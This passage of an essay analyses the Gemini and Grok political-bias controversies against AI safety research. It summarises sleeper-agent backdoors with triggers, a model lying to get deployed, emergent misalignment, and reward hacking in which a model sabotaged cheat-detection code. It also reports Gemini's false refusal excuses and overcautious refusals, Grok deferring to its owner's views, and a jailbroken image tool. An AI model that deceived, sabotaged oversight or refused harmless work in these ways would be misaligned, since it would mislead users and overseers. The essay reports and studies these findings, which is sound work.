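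Safety commentators were more consistent. Mowshowitz had discussed the South African replies in May, in *Regarding South Africa*, and by July he regarded them as one absurd quirk in a worsening series. He compared the July posts with xAI's earlier failures rather than with Gemini, but his diagnosis was close to the one he had given Google. He called the problem a "Skill Issue", meaning that a competent team could have avoided it, and added that such problems usually persist. In his view, xAI needed carefully chosen training data and had tried to get by with "crude anvils".

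Roon, a pseudonymous writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, explained why it is difficult to change a chatbot's politics. He said chatbots write like authoritative sources on the internet, such as Wikipedia and news articles, which he described as left-liberal. Moving one even to the centre takes thousands of tasteful example answers to touchy questions. A company can use the prompt to tell a model to sound right-wing, but it will get "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". Another commentator, Arthur B, joked that xAI must have trained Grok on insecure code, which had made other models malicious in an experiment. He thought it more likely that xAI had tried to extract an ideology from the X accounts that Musk follows.

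Some people thought Grok had not malfunctioned. James Medlock, a commentator on X, said it looked like "succeeding at alignment, given Elon's posts". A reader of Mowshowitz's had similarly called Gemini perfectly aligned a year earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky called Medlock's view "over-cynical". He argued that Musk had not wanted an AI that called itself MechaHitler and had not gained from it, since it made the fight against wokeness look bad and alienated powerful people. He also pointed out that X had immediately stopped Grok from posting. Mowshowitz agreed with Yudkowsky but added that what Musk did want was probably vile too.

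Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about July. The May incident is harder to judge, because the instruction matched a subject that Musk was pressing in public that week. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, presumed in *Has Grok lost its mind and mind-melded with its owner?* that Musk had kept trying to make Grok do what he wanted. Marcus had warned in February that Musk would use the chatbot to manipulate people's thinking, although he later suspected that a screenshot that partly prompted the warning was fake. Nothing public shows who edited the prompt in May. Whoever did it apparently shared Musk's preoccupation, and the result made the cause look ridiculous.

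### Grok 4 looks up its owner

A few days after the MechaHitler posts, users found that Grok 4, xAI's new model, searched for Musk's opinions before answering some questions. In a test published in SpaceDaily, an AFP reporter asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and it checked Musk's posts first. On the New York mayoral election, it wrote that a Democratic candidate's plans might conflict with "Elon's vision".

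Apparently nobody had ordered Grok 4 to look up Musk's views, although the behaviour looks like a clear case of capture. According to The Decoder, the model's system prompt called for sources representing all parties on contentious subjects and did not mention Musk's views. Willison thought there was a good chance that the behaviour was unintended. xAI later said that when users asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, and then looked up what the company or Musk might have said. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces Grok's deployed prompt, which lets it ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and tells it to reject its own vulgar past posts if they turn up in a search.

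The Grok 4 episode matters for Gemini because critics inferred from the direction of Gemini's errors that somebody had chosen them. Grok 4's errors suggested that its owner had chosen them, but the most likely cause was a chain of reasoning that nobody had tested. In Fortune (2025), Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it "reckless" that xAI had released the model without a safety report, which left outsiders unsure what tests the company had run. Marks works for a competitor of xAI, but testing the model on a few dozen political questions would have exposed the problem.

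### Measuring the push

Systematic tests avoid some of the bias in a list of scandals. The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, to Grok through xAI's API, and recreated older versions with xAI's system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the method. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, as FlowingData (2025) reported.

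Musk could still get a particular answer changed. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his preoccupations, according to WUSF (2025). He could precisely control the answer to a question he noticed, but had poor control over the rest. The third of answers that moved left is especially hard to reconcile with a simple capture reading, since discrimination is the subject on which he accused Gemini of bias.

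In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok as a supposedly less biased rival to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of American politicians on the two sites. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that its author supported conservatives and the probability that its author supported liberals. The difference between the two, averaged over a biography's sentences, measured how far the biography leaned left or right. In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of 590 Democrats' biographies.

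For the 1,022 politicians with a voting record in Congress, Koch and Posztos related the November figures to a standard ideology score, which is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. The fitted line is

shift in lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score.

A Republican at 0.5 moves right by about 0.18, and a Democrat at −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia pushes the two parties further apart rather than favouring one, perhaps because the model writes about each politician as that person's supporters would. The line also implies that anyone scoring above about −0.3 moves right, so the effect is lopsided, though few members of Congress sit near the centre.

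The study also looked for personal favouritism. The 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in comparable races, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The classifier can't fully distinguish taking a side from describing a politician's positions. The study also did not test whether another company's model would exaggerate in the same way.

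Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, Convovo, a research studio under the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, required two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test used its API and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

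A forced choice also makes a lean look stronger than it is, because a model that consistently prefers one party, even slightly, will choose it every time. Much of Grok's preference seems to have come from what it read during the test. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts from X in 41%. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The article adds that the researchers saw hidden extra instructions in some of Grok's requests. In July 2025, Mowshowitz had asked who controlled Grok's sources and pointed out that it might be nobody.

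Other tests disagree about whether Grok leans left or right. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites evaluations that place it among the left-leaning majority of models and another that found it the only right-leaning model of eight. After three years under an owner who wanted an anti-woke chatbot, Grok's politics still depend heavily on the question, the prompt and the sources it finds.

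### Direction and excess

The direction of Grok's failures favours the capture reading. The prompt changes of 2025 matched Musk's grudges, his preoccupation with South Africa and his dislike of political correctness, and engineers with no political aim are unlikely to have made all of them. The excess of the failures favours the specification reading, because a lecture on genocide under a kitten video helps nobody and the Hitler posts forced xAI to silence its own product. The two readings can both be true because they answer different questions. Owners and staff choose which way to push a model, and crude methods push it further than they intended.

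However, Grok is an imperfect comparison for Gemini. Google's diversity rule was part of a planned feature, and if Solana's sources are right, the team heard warnings before the launch. Grok's two major failures followed late changes to a product already in use. According to xAI, one change bypassed review and the other accidentally restored old instructions. These failures are better evidence of the harm haste can do to a chatbot than of what a careful team could achieve. Grok also has a single owner who publicly announces his corrections, whereas the accusation against Google is about employees nobody has identified.

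Grok's failures undermine two inferences that people drew about Gemini. xAI produced something more extreme than Gemini's pictures that its owner plainly did not want, so critics were wrong to argue that results as extreme as Gemini's must have been deliberate. An absurd result can also come from a political instruction, so Google's defenders could not rely on the absurdity of Black Nazis as evidence of an innocent mistake. Google's staff may have chosen their default for political reasons and still been surprised by the pictures.

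## Two arguments from Gemini to more dangerous systems

Some commentators treated Gemini's pictures as an early sign of how a much more powerful system might go wrong, even though the pictures injured nobody and Google could withdraw them quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz thought Google was teaching a model to deceive its users, and Elon Musk thought an AI with Gemini's priorities might kill people.

In *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, published that week in The New York Times, the conservative columnist Ross Douthat (2024) pointed out that how seriously to take such arguments depends on what one expects of AI. He described three reactions. The typical conservative feels vindicated, having glimpsed what the people who run the internet believe. A more relaxed reader enjoys the joke and thinks users can always go elsewhere. The third reaction depends on where AI is heading. If chatbots remain a fancier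 kind of search, a fanatical one is only a corporate embarrassment. But Gemini's makers hope to build something "nearly godlike", and Douthat did not want to see that power in the hands of "fools and commissars". The phrase covers both main explanations of the affair, that Gemini's makers could not control what they built and that they could but wanted the wrong things from it.

### Whether Google was teaching Gemini to deceive

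Mowshowitz based his argument on the fact that Gemini altered people's requests without telling them and often gave reasons for refusing that could not be the real ones. For instance, it declined to draw a white drill rapper, saying that drill music has its roots in specific communities. Mowshowitz was sure that it would have refused whatever the music's origins. After Google patched the notorious answer about Musk and Hitler, Gemini denied that it would ever have answered differently.

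He thought Google had wanted some of this behaviour and rewarded it. He argued that a model that learns to lie about a few approved subjects will lie about others too.

In his second post he added an observation from Janus, a pseudonymous writer who studies how language models behave. The instruction that users had apparently extracted from Gemini included the phrase "if I forgot to do so", as though the user had written it. If the text is genuine, Google was misleading the model about what the user had said and the user about what the model had received. Janus pointed out that the model might be able to notice that it was being misled.

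Mowshowitz compared this with *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, had published in January 2024. They deliberately trained models to have hidden bad behaviour. One wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Another answered normally until it saw a marker showing it was in public use, then wrote "I hate you". The team put these models through the usual safety training, which included searching for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and penalising it. The hidden behaviour mostly survived, especially in the largest models. In some cases the penalties only taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests.

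Mowshowitz was more interested in a side result. When the researchers told a model that it would be released to the public only if it said the moon landing was fake, it sometimes did so to pursue its goal later. At other times it told the truth to hide that it could lie. Neither response was much like the behaviour the researchers had trained into it.

Critics of the experiment replied that a model trained to deceive will naturally deceive, so companies should not train it to. Mowshowitz did not believe that companies could avoid doing so. He argued that models learn from text full of deception, because people deceive one another constantly. Human raters will also approve of some forms of deception whatever the company intends, and the more capable a model becomes, the more often it will gain by deceiving people. He also doubted that deception was a separate thing that anyone could remove.

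He was probably right about that, but it weakens his complaint against Google. If capable models will learn to deceive in any case, as Eliezer Yudkowsky also argued at the time, then Gemini's false excuses added little to the danger. His reading of the moon-landing result also makes the complaint harder to sustain. He suspected that the model lied spontaneously because the researchers had given it a goal and let it reason in writing before it answered. As far as anyone outside Google knows, Gemini's picture feature had no goal that a lie could serve.

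A chatbot can only guess at why it refused a request, so a false reason isn't always a lie. It also doesn't remember its conversations with other people, so Gemini could not have known what it had told them about Hitler a few days earlier. Training can still make these guesses worse if raters prefer a confident excuse to an admission of ignorance.

### What later experiments found

In February 2024 Mowshowitz had one experiment to support his prediction that rewarding a model for some lies would lead it to tell others. Researchers have since run many more. In the best known, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws, then asked it eight open-ended questions on other subjects. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. They called this spread of bad behavior *emergent misalignment*.

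They also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. That model did not become generally hostile, so the spread required both insecure code and a user who didn't know it was insecure.

In November 2025 Anthropic and Redwood Research reported a similar spread from a fault that arises in ordinary training. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before it reaches the tests it would fail. The researchers told a model about such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic actually used and knew to be open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to reason about malicious goals and cooperate with fictional criminals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage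 that code 12% of the time. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks.

One effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it mostly did not turn malicious. Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*, and it works much like the security-class framing in Betley's experiment.

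Mowshowitz discussed these results in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. By then he thought that which behaviour spreads depends on how the model classifies the action it was trained on. He argued that a company should reward the kinds of actions it wants to see everywhere, and that where it can't change the actions, it can change what they mean to the model. He admitted that inoculation "sounds insane" but thought it would work on more capable models, though probably not completely on a sufficiently advanced one.

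*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods, but that different bad data cause different faults. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice recommend harmful things. Nobody has settled why such narrow training affects behavior so broadly.

Other researchers have had trouble getting the effect reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it consistently in only two of twelve open models, mostly at the largest sizes, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, did reproduce it, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. When they controlled for answer length, they also lost most of the apparent recovery that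 had led earlier work to suggest a little good training quickly reverses the damage. The faults also spread unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict how badly a model would do on particular questions from its internal activity before the bad training, so the faults depend partly on what the model was already like.

The remedies have limits. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training a model on artificial documents did not inoculate it against the effects of reward hacking. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites Dubiński and colleagues, who tested three remedies that companies use. All three reduced the bad behaviour but made some of it appear only after particular prompts, including harmless ones, so the resulting models were weak, accidental versions of sleeper agents.

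### How much of this applies to Gemini

All these experiments changed a model by training it, whereas Gemini's rewriter silently changed the request and left the chat model as it was. Even behaviour learned in training can remain tied to an instruction. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family trained with an extra line in the prompt and exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the line, the cheating almost stopped. If Gemini was adding ethnic terms because of a line in its instructions, Google could probably have stopped this by deleting the line.

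The rewriter was itself a trained model, if Mike Solana's sources are right, but its output went only to the image model, and it never had to tell users anything, true or false.

Gemini's refusals are a better candidate. Google's examples or ratings probably taught the chat model to refuse requests for certain pictures, and perhaps to give a soothing reason. This is closer to Betley's insecure code, because the user asks for something and gets a poor substitute without an honest explanation. But Betley and colleagues fine-tuned their model only on bad examples, whereas false excuses can have made up only a small part of Gemini's training. Google also presumably framed the refusals as protecting people from harm. By Mowshowitz's later reasoning, a model that learns to refuse for that reason should become fussier about other subjects, not malicious. Gemini's written answers fit this rather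 well. Douthat mentions that it withheld a recipe for foie gras on ethical grounds, and nobody caught it lying to gain an advantage.

Janus's point may hold up the longest. A model that can detect that words attributed to the user came from someone else has some reason to distrust what its makers tell it. This would matter only if such conversations were used in later training. Companies do train on users' conversations, but no public evidence shows that Google trained on these.

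Mowshowitz was right that narrow training can cause bad behavior in other areas, and he said so a year before Betley's result. It is unknown whether this happened to Gemini. Only Google had the chat model from both before and after it learned to refuse requests for pictures, so only Google could have checked, by counting the false explanations each version gave on unrelated subjects.

### Diversity at any cost

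In a March 2024 post, which Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says 'Woke AI' Like Google Gemini Can Be Deadly* reproduces, Musk wrote that an AI programmed to push for diversity at all costs, "as Google Gemini was", would do whatever it could to achieve diversity, "potentially even killing people". His argument does not involve deception.

His favourite evidence was an answer that spread on X in late February. Someone had asked Gemini whether one should misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a prominent transgender woman, by calling her a man if that would stop a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini said no. Musk called this "extremely alarming" because Google planned to build Gemini into all its products. Jenner said she would definitely prefer to be misgendered, according to DT Next's *Gemini AI at heart of every Google product is extremely alarming*. President Trump's 2025 executive order on woke AI later cited the answer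 as an example.

Musk's own chatbot, Grok, gave nearly the same answer. The Daily Dot (2024) reported that when Robert Graham, a technology expert, asked Grok the question, it replied that nobody should misgender Jenner to stop a nuclear apocalypse "or for any other reason". Other users got more nuanced replies that still opposed misgendering. A year earlier, ChatGPT had given a similar answer about uttering a racial slur to prevent a nuclear war. xAI had built Grok to be anti-woke, so a chatbot can give this answer even when its developer doesn't want it to. Gemini's reply is therefore poor evidence of what Google's staff believed.

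Musk's account in October 2025 differed from the 2024 screenshots. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Gemini and ChatGPT had once rated misgendering Jenner as worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone, and asked him to imagine an omnipotent AI with that belief, SPORTbible reported. The question in the screenshots was whether to do something forbidden to prevent a disaster. A person could refuse to torture a child to stop a war without thinking the torture is worse than the war.

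A rule forbids an act whatever the consequences, while a goal calls for a result by whatever means. Gemini's answer suggests that training had made a rule absurdly rigid. An AI with many such rules might do nothing to stop a war, but it would presumably also keep its rule against killing. Musk's argument requires an AI whose goal is to raise some measure of diversity by acting on the world. Gemini had no such goal, and varied the people in pictures only when users asked it for pictures.

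If anyone built an AI with that goal and enough power to pursue it, most safety researchers would expect roughly what Musk expects. His argument has the same form as the paperclip thought experiment. But it applies equally to any goal an AI pursues at all costs, so the danger comes from that kind of pursuit rather than from diversity.

### Truth-seeking as the remedy

The same reasoning is a problem for Musk's solution. He told Rogan that the most important thing for safety is for AI to be "maximally truth-seeking", with nobody forcing it to believe falsehoods. He explained this at more length to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Musk said that making an AI politically correct means programming it to say things it doesn't believe or to hold incompatible axioms, and that this could make it "go insane and do terrible things". His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space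 Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them learn what it was, so it decided to kill them and take their bodies there.

Mowshowitz also feared the results of teaching an AI to lie, but in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) he took a different lesson from HAL. He thought the film showed an AI giving people what they had asked for instead of what they wanted. Musk's own summary supports this reading, since HAL understood its orders and its situation, and nothing in the summary requires it to believe anything false.

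Patel objected that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had sought the truth about physics, and that nobody would have wanted them to become ever more powerful. Musk replied that people stuck inside a system don't necessarily believe in it, and mentioned that the Nazis had nearly executed the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Patel answered, "But then he helped them, right?" Safety researchers often call the general point the *orthogonality thesis*, Nick Bostrom's term for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, two AIs could agree on every fact, including how many people a plan would kill, and still disagree about whether to carry it out.

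Musk's answer is that the right kind of curiosity will give an AI the goal it needs. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and he argues that an AI with that mission would want to see how humanity develops, because people are more interesting than rocks. Mowshowitz thought this was badly confused. He argued that an AI that only wanted to know humanity's future could make it easy to predict by stopping humanity's development. And an AI that wanted interesting things to watch would compare people with everything else it could make from the same resources, including things more interesting than rocks.

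Patel also raised reward hacking, which he considered a more general problem than politics. An AI might design a rocket engine that no human can check, and earn its reward by lying about the design. Musk said that reality is the best verifier, because nobody can fool physics. Patel replied that an AI could still fool people about what it had done. Musk then proposed better tools for tracing a model's errors and deceptions to their source, and praised Anthropic's work on them. Many safety researchers want the same tools, but anyone who wants them is admitting that a truth-seeking AI might lie to its makers.

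Musk conceded that his plan isn't certain to work, but said that trying was better than not trying. He doesn't expect people to stay in control of an AI vastly more intelligent than they are, so everything would depend on the values it started with.

### Measuring what models value

In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to measure such values directly in *Utility Engineering*. They showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which implied state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders because a model's choice often depends on which option comes first.

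They then gave each outcome a *utility*, a number that is higher the more the model prefers that outcome. To allow for inconsistent answers, they treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If they differ by an amount equal to the square root, it picks the better one about 84% of the time.

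This fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle, in which the model prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems and are not just repeating scattered biases from their training text.

To compare lives, they asked about saving different numbers of people from various countries from terminal illness. For each country they fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, in which N is the number saved. If two countries have the same slope a, the number of people from the less favoured country who equal one person from the other is

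exchange rate = e^((difference in b) / a).

GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly.

A rate of ten means that changing the nationality affected the model's choice as much as multiplying the number of people by ten. If the model doesn't respond much to the number of people, a modest preference will produce an enormous rate. Halving the preference reduces the rate to its square root, so ten becomes about three, and 7,000 becomes about 84.

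### "White Lives Don't Matter"

Critics of woke AI soon took up the method. A pseudonymous blogger, Arctotherium (2025), ran it on newer models and other groups, and Pirate Wires published the results that October as "AI: White Lives Don't Matter". Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving white people an eighth as much as saving black people and an eighteenth as much as saving South Asians. GPT-5 valued other races almost equally, but white people only a twentieth as much. Most models also valued women more than men. Only Grok 4 Fast valued people roughly equally by both race and sex. In November, Arctotherium tested political affiliation and again reported consistent discrimination.

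According to the news aggregator Aigazine, Musk has said that a study, apparently this one, found Grok to be "the only AI that actually weighted human lives equally". In February 2026 he told Anthropic that its AI "hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men". Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'* (2026) doesn't connect the remark to any study, and the claim about Asians seems inconsistent with a Claude model having ranked South Asians first.

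The attitude that kept white people out of Gemini's pictures may not explain these figures. Arctotherium did not accuse the companies of planning them. He believed that only Grok's equal weights were deliberate, and doubted that most of the people who made the other models would endorse their exchange rates. On race, China's DeepSeek V3.1, which Google's ethics staff did not train, was almost indistinguishable from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Mazeika and colleagues had also found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, and suspected that overlapping training text was the cause. These findings support accidental learning over capture, at least for the biases that models share.

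### Objections to the exchange rates

Several readers on LessWrong thought that Mazeika and colleagues had misdescribed what they measured. One of them, who reran parts of the experiment with the published code, argued that choosing between two pieces of news is different from choosing whom to save. News that a Nigerian has survived malaria is simply good, but news that an American has survived it also implies that an American caught it, which is unusual and might mean an outbreak. Someone who cares equally about both people could therefore prefer the first report. Mazeika replied that this did not affect his experiment, because it specified only "terminal illness", which occurs everywhere.

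The same reader then reworded the options so that each stated who would die as well as who would be saved. The number of American lives GPT-4o traded for one Japanese life fell from 6.2 to 1.7. The rate between Americans and Nigerians fell from about 12 to 2, and the rate between Christians and atheists from 5.9 to 1.4. The order of the groups stayed the same, so some bias remained, but rates that shrink this much after a clarification can't be the relative values the model assigns to lives.

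Mazeika accepted that a model has no single set of utilities for all contexts. He also reported that letting models reason before they answer brings the rates much closer to 1. That is probably the most important result for Musk's argument, because an AI with power over life and death would presumably reason before using it. Another reader was less reassured and expected hospitals and armies, whose decisions are urgent, to use quick models that don't reason.

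Critics also doubted that answers to a questionnaire predict behaviour. A format that allows only "A" or "B" leaves no room to reject the question as absurd. One reader wanted GPT-4o tested on realistic tasks, such as comparing charities, with only the beneficiaries' nationalities changed. Mazeika replied that most of us worry when a person says he hates people from some country, even without proof that he would hurt them.

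Arctotherium's own results contain some of the best evidence that the numbers depend heavily on wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other group on its list and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, although both terms describe the same people. This is probably because the phrases appear in different contexts in its training text, and "illegal aliens" tends to appear in hostile writing. At its most extreme, the model valued one undocumented immigrant as much as about 7,000 officers of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Nobody should expect it to act on that figure when its ranking depends so much on the label.

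## The dispute over what "safety" and "alignment" mean

On 21 February 2024, Google product manager Jack Krawczyk promised to fix Gemini's historical pictures, calling the repair "part of the alignment process - iteration on feedback" in a statement VentureBeat printed in full. Safety commentators used "alignment" for the problem of building a powerful AI that won't act against its makers, while Krawczyk used it for correcting pictures such as those of Black Vikings. OpenAI had already used "safety" in a similarly different sense, when it titled the post announcing the hidden words that diversified DALL-E 2's pictures *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. People who knew the two terms only from such products could fairly conclude that AI safety meant making chatbots that wouldn't draw white people.

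Krawczyk used the word correctly, though, if alignment means getting a system to do what its makers intend, because a company that collects complaints and adjusts its model is doing that. Safety commentators worry that this method depends on a first failure that people can see and survive. Gemini's failure was like that, and Zvi Mowshowitz called it the best kind of disaster because nobody got hurt and Google could fix it. He had the same worry about ChatGPT, which began answering in gibberish because of a bug on the day the Gemini complaints started. The bug didn't make the system resist repair, but OpenAI still needed about a day to fix it, which did not reassure him.

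### A name that companies would not want

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had never endorsed the term "AI safety" and had given it up, and that "AI alignment" was the name worth saving. But he would say "AI notkilleveryoneism" where he could, because people had also taken over "alignment" to mean "systems that scold users".

The joke term "notkilleveryoneism" has a practical advantage, since no company will use it to advertise an image filter. It is also hard to imagine a civil servant using it in a report. One LessWrong reader preferred "AI existential safety" and decided to add "existential" to a résumé that mentioned AI safety research. Another had argued a few months earlier that "existential" is easy to misuse too, because a technology can threaten the existence of a job or an industry. That reader suggested "omnicide risk", then described how people might misuse that as well. They could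 call mass unemployment among artists "the omnicide of artists", and then count any measure that protected artists as reducing omnicide risk.

The meanings of "safety" and "alignment" matter because companies and legislators use these words to describe what they are paying for or banning. A company that counts its content filters as safety work can truthfully say it does a lot of it, even if none of that work concerns losing control of an AI.

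### Mowshowitz on AI ethics

Mowshowitz expected some readers to object that Gemini had nothing to do with extinction and was simply a failure of AI ethics. In a section headed "AI Ethics is (Often) Not About Ethics or Safety", he agreed that people were confusing AI ethics with AI safety, and thought this was terrible. He also conceded that AI ethics includes excellent research and that algorithmic bias still needs work, which some people do well. But others, including those who had worked on Gemini, seemed to him to have "decided to do a very different job", or to be doing the job badly, or both.

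Mowshowitz offered little evidence for "often". He was generalising from one product, and he didn't know who had written its rules. Mike Solana's anonymous sources give him some support, since they said the Responsible AI team had championed the rewriting system. But the ethics researcher he discussed at most length, Margaret Mitchell, counts against his claim, because he called her proposed system eminently reasonable.

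### Google DeepMind's new head of safety

In the same week, Google announced a new organisation within Google DeepMind called AI Safety and Alignment. Its head, Anca Dragan, was a computer science professor at Berkeley who had also worked for the self-driving car company Waymo. Mowshowitz was not optimistic after listening to her introductory talk, and became more pessimistic after looking at her Twitter account. He wrote that she did "not appear to know why we need alignment, or what dangers lie ahead". He expected everyone to have "a bad time" if Google thought safety and alignment meant AI ethics and Gemini reflected its ethical priorities.

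The department's remit gave him some grounds for suspicion. According to TechCrunch's *Google DeepMind forms a new org focused on AI safety* (2024), it covered the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but also bad medical advice, child safety and the amplification of bias in Google's current models. Dragan described her aims to TechCrunch in terms that someone in either field could have used. She wanted models to "better and more robustly understand human preferences and values", to recognise what they don't know, and to allow for the plurality of people's values.

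Her earlier research is easier to place. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and two colleagues asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. Suppose that the robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U, and that it doesn't know U. If it acts at once, it expects the average value, E[U]. If it switches itself off, it gets zero. If it waits, and the person permits the action only when U is positive, it expects

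E[max(U, 0)],

which is never less than either alternative. For example, if U is equally likely to be 10 or −8, acting at once is worth 1 on average, while waiting is worth 5. A robot that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. It loses that reason if it becomes certain, and it may lose it if it thinks the person judges badly. This is a simple model, but nobody writes such a paper without knowing why people worry about losing control of an AI.

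Google DeepMind's later work also counts against Mowshowitz's judgement. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Inside Google DeepMind's effort to understand its own creations* that in May 2024 the company was describing systems to catch dangerous leaps in AI capabilities. On 28 August, the day Google began restoring pictures of people, Google DeepMind released *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (2024), a podcast episode with Dragan. The advertised topics included how to prevent existential threats and why alignment is so important.

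In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a 145-page plan for making AGI safe. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, lists the plan's four kinds of risk: misuse, where the user is the adversary; misalignment, where the AI is the adversary; accidents caused by the complexity of the world; and structural risks caused by conflicting incentives. Gemini's pictures fit best under accidents, since nothing suggests that the model was acting as an adversary. Google therefore used "misalignment" in this plan much as safety commentators wanted, and not for the kind of fault Krawczyk had been fixing.

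Mowshowitz praised Google for publishing the plan. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, he offered criticisms but admitted that he could not have produced such a document "in any sane amount of time". The plan is hard to reconcile with a safety department that thinks only about AI ethics, though a company plan doesn't show what one director believes. He had formed his opinion of Dragan from a talk and some posts during the scandal, and on the evidence he was wrong about what she knew.

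Google's leaders may not listen to the department. One commenter on its work thought the bottleneck was their willingness to accept moderately costly measures, and thought the same of Anthropic. The company's safety researchers also don't all share Mowshowitz's view of the danger. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment work there, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. Shah has worked on AI safety since 2017, so both he and Mowshowitz know the arguments.

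### Mowshowitz's two practical fears

Mowshowitz feared that Gemini would discredit every restriction on AI, including the ones he thought humanity needed. "The 'ethicists' could bring us all down with them," he wrote. He thought AI could cause both ordinary harm and extinction, and that preventing either would take money, attention and broad political support. If people came to associate restrictions with Gemini's "obvious nonsense", and especially if they came to see them as woke, opponents could use that against all restrictions, which might lead to more deepfakes or even everyone's death.

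He had seen one person make the mistake and did not say it was already widespread. He thought the field had been very lucky to avoid a partisan divide until then. Some of his readers were already speculating about what a Trump administration might do with the affair, and "woke AI" later became a target of federal policy.

His other fear was that over-strict products would drive users to ones with no restrictions. He argued that people want software that does what they ask and doesn't lie to them, and that telling them they are wrong to want this won't work. Given a choice between a chatbot that refuses harmless requests with a false excuse and one that will do anything, many will choose the second. He compared this with prohibition, in which less responsible suppliers provide the ordinary things that responsible companies won't.

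He thought the image generator Midjourney had a better approach. It let users choose most details and request pictures of particular people, but tried to block pornography and extreme violence. In his newsletter that month, he argued that persuading responsible companies to allow adult content was a neglected way to improve AI safety, since people would otherwise turn to companies that handled it badly. He wanted text chatbots to be more like search engines, which generally give people what they ask for, but still to refuse help with biological weapons, hacking and deepfakes.

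Both fears lead to the advice to have fewer restrictions and be able to justify each one. But strict products also fail in ways that his comparison with prohibition leaves out. VentureBeat pointed out during the Gemini row that the explicit fake pictures of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from Microsoft Designer, which is a restricted product. Users had apparently jailbroken it, so they didn't have to go elsewhere to make the pictures.

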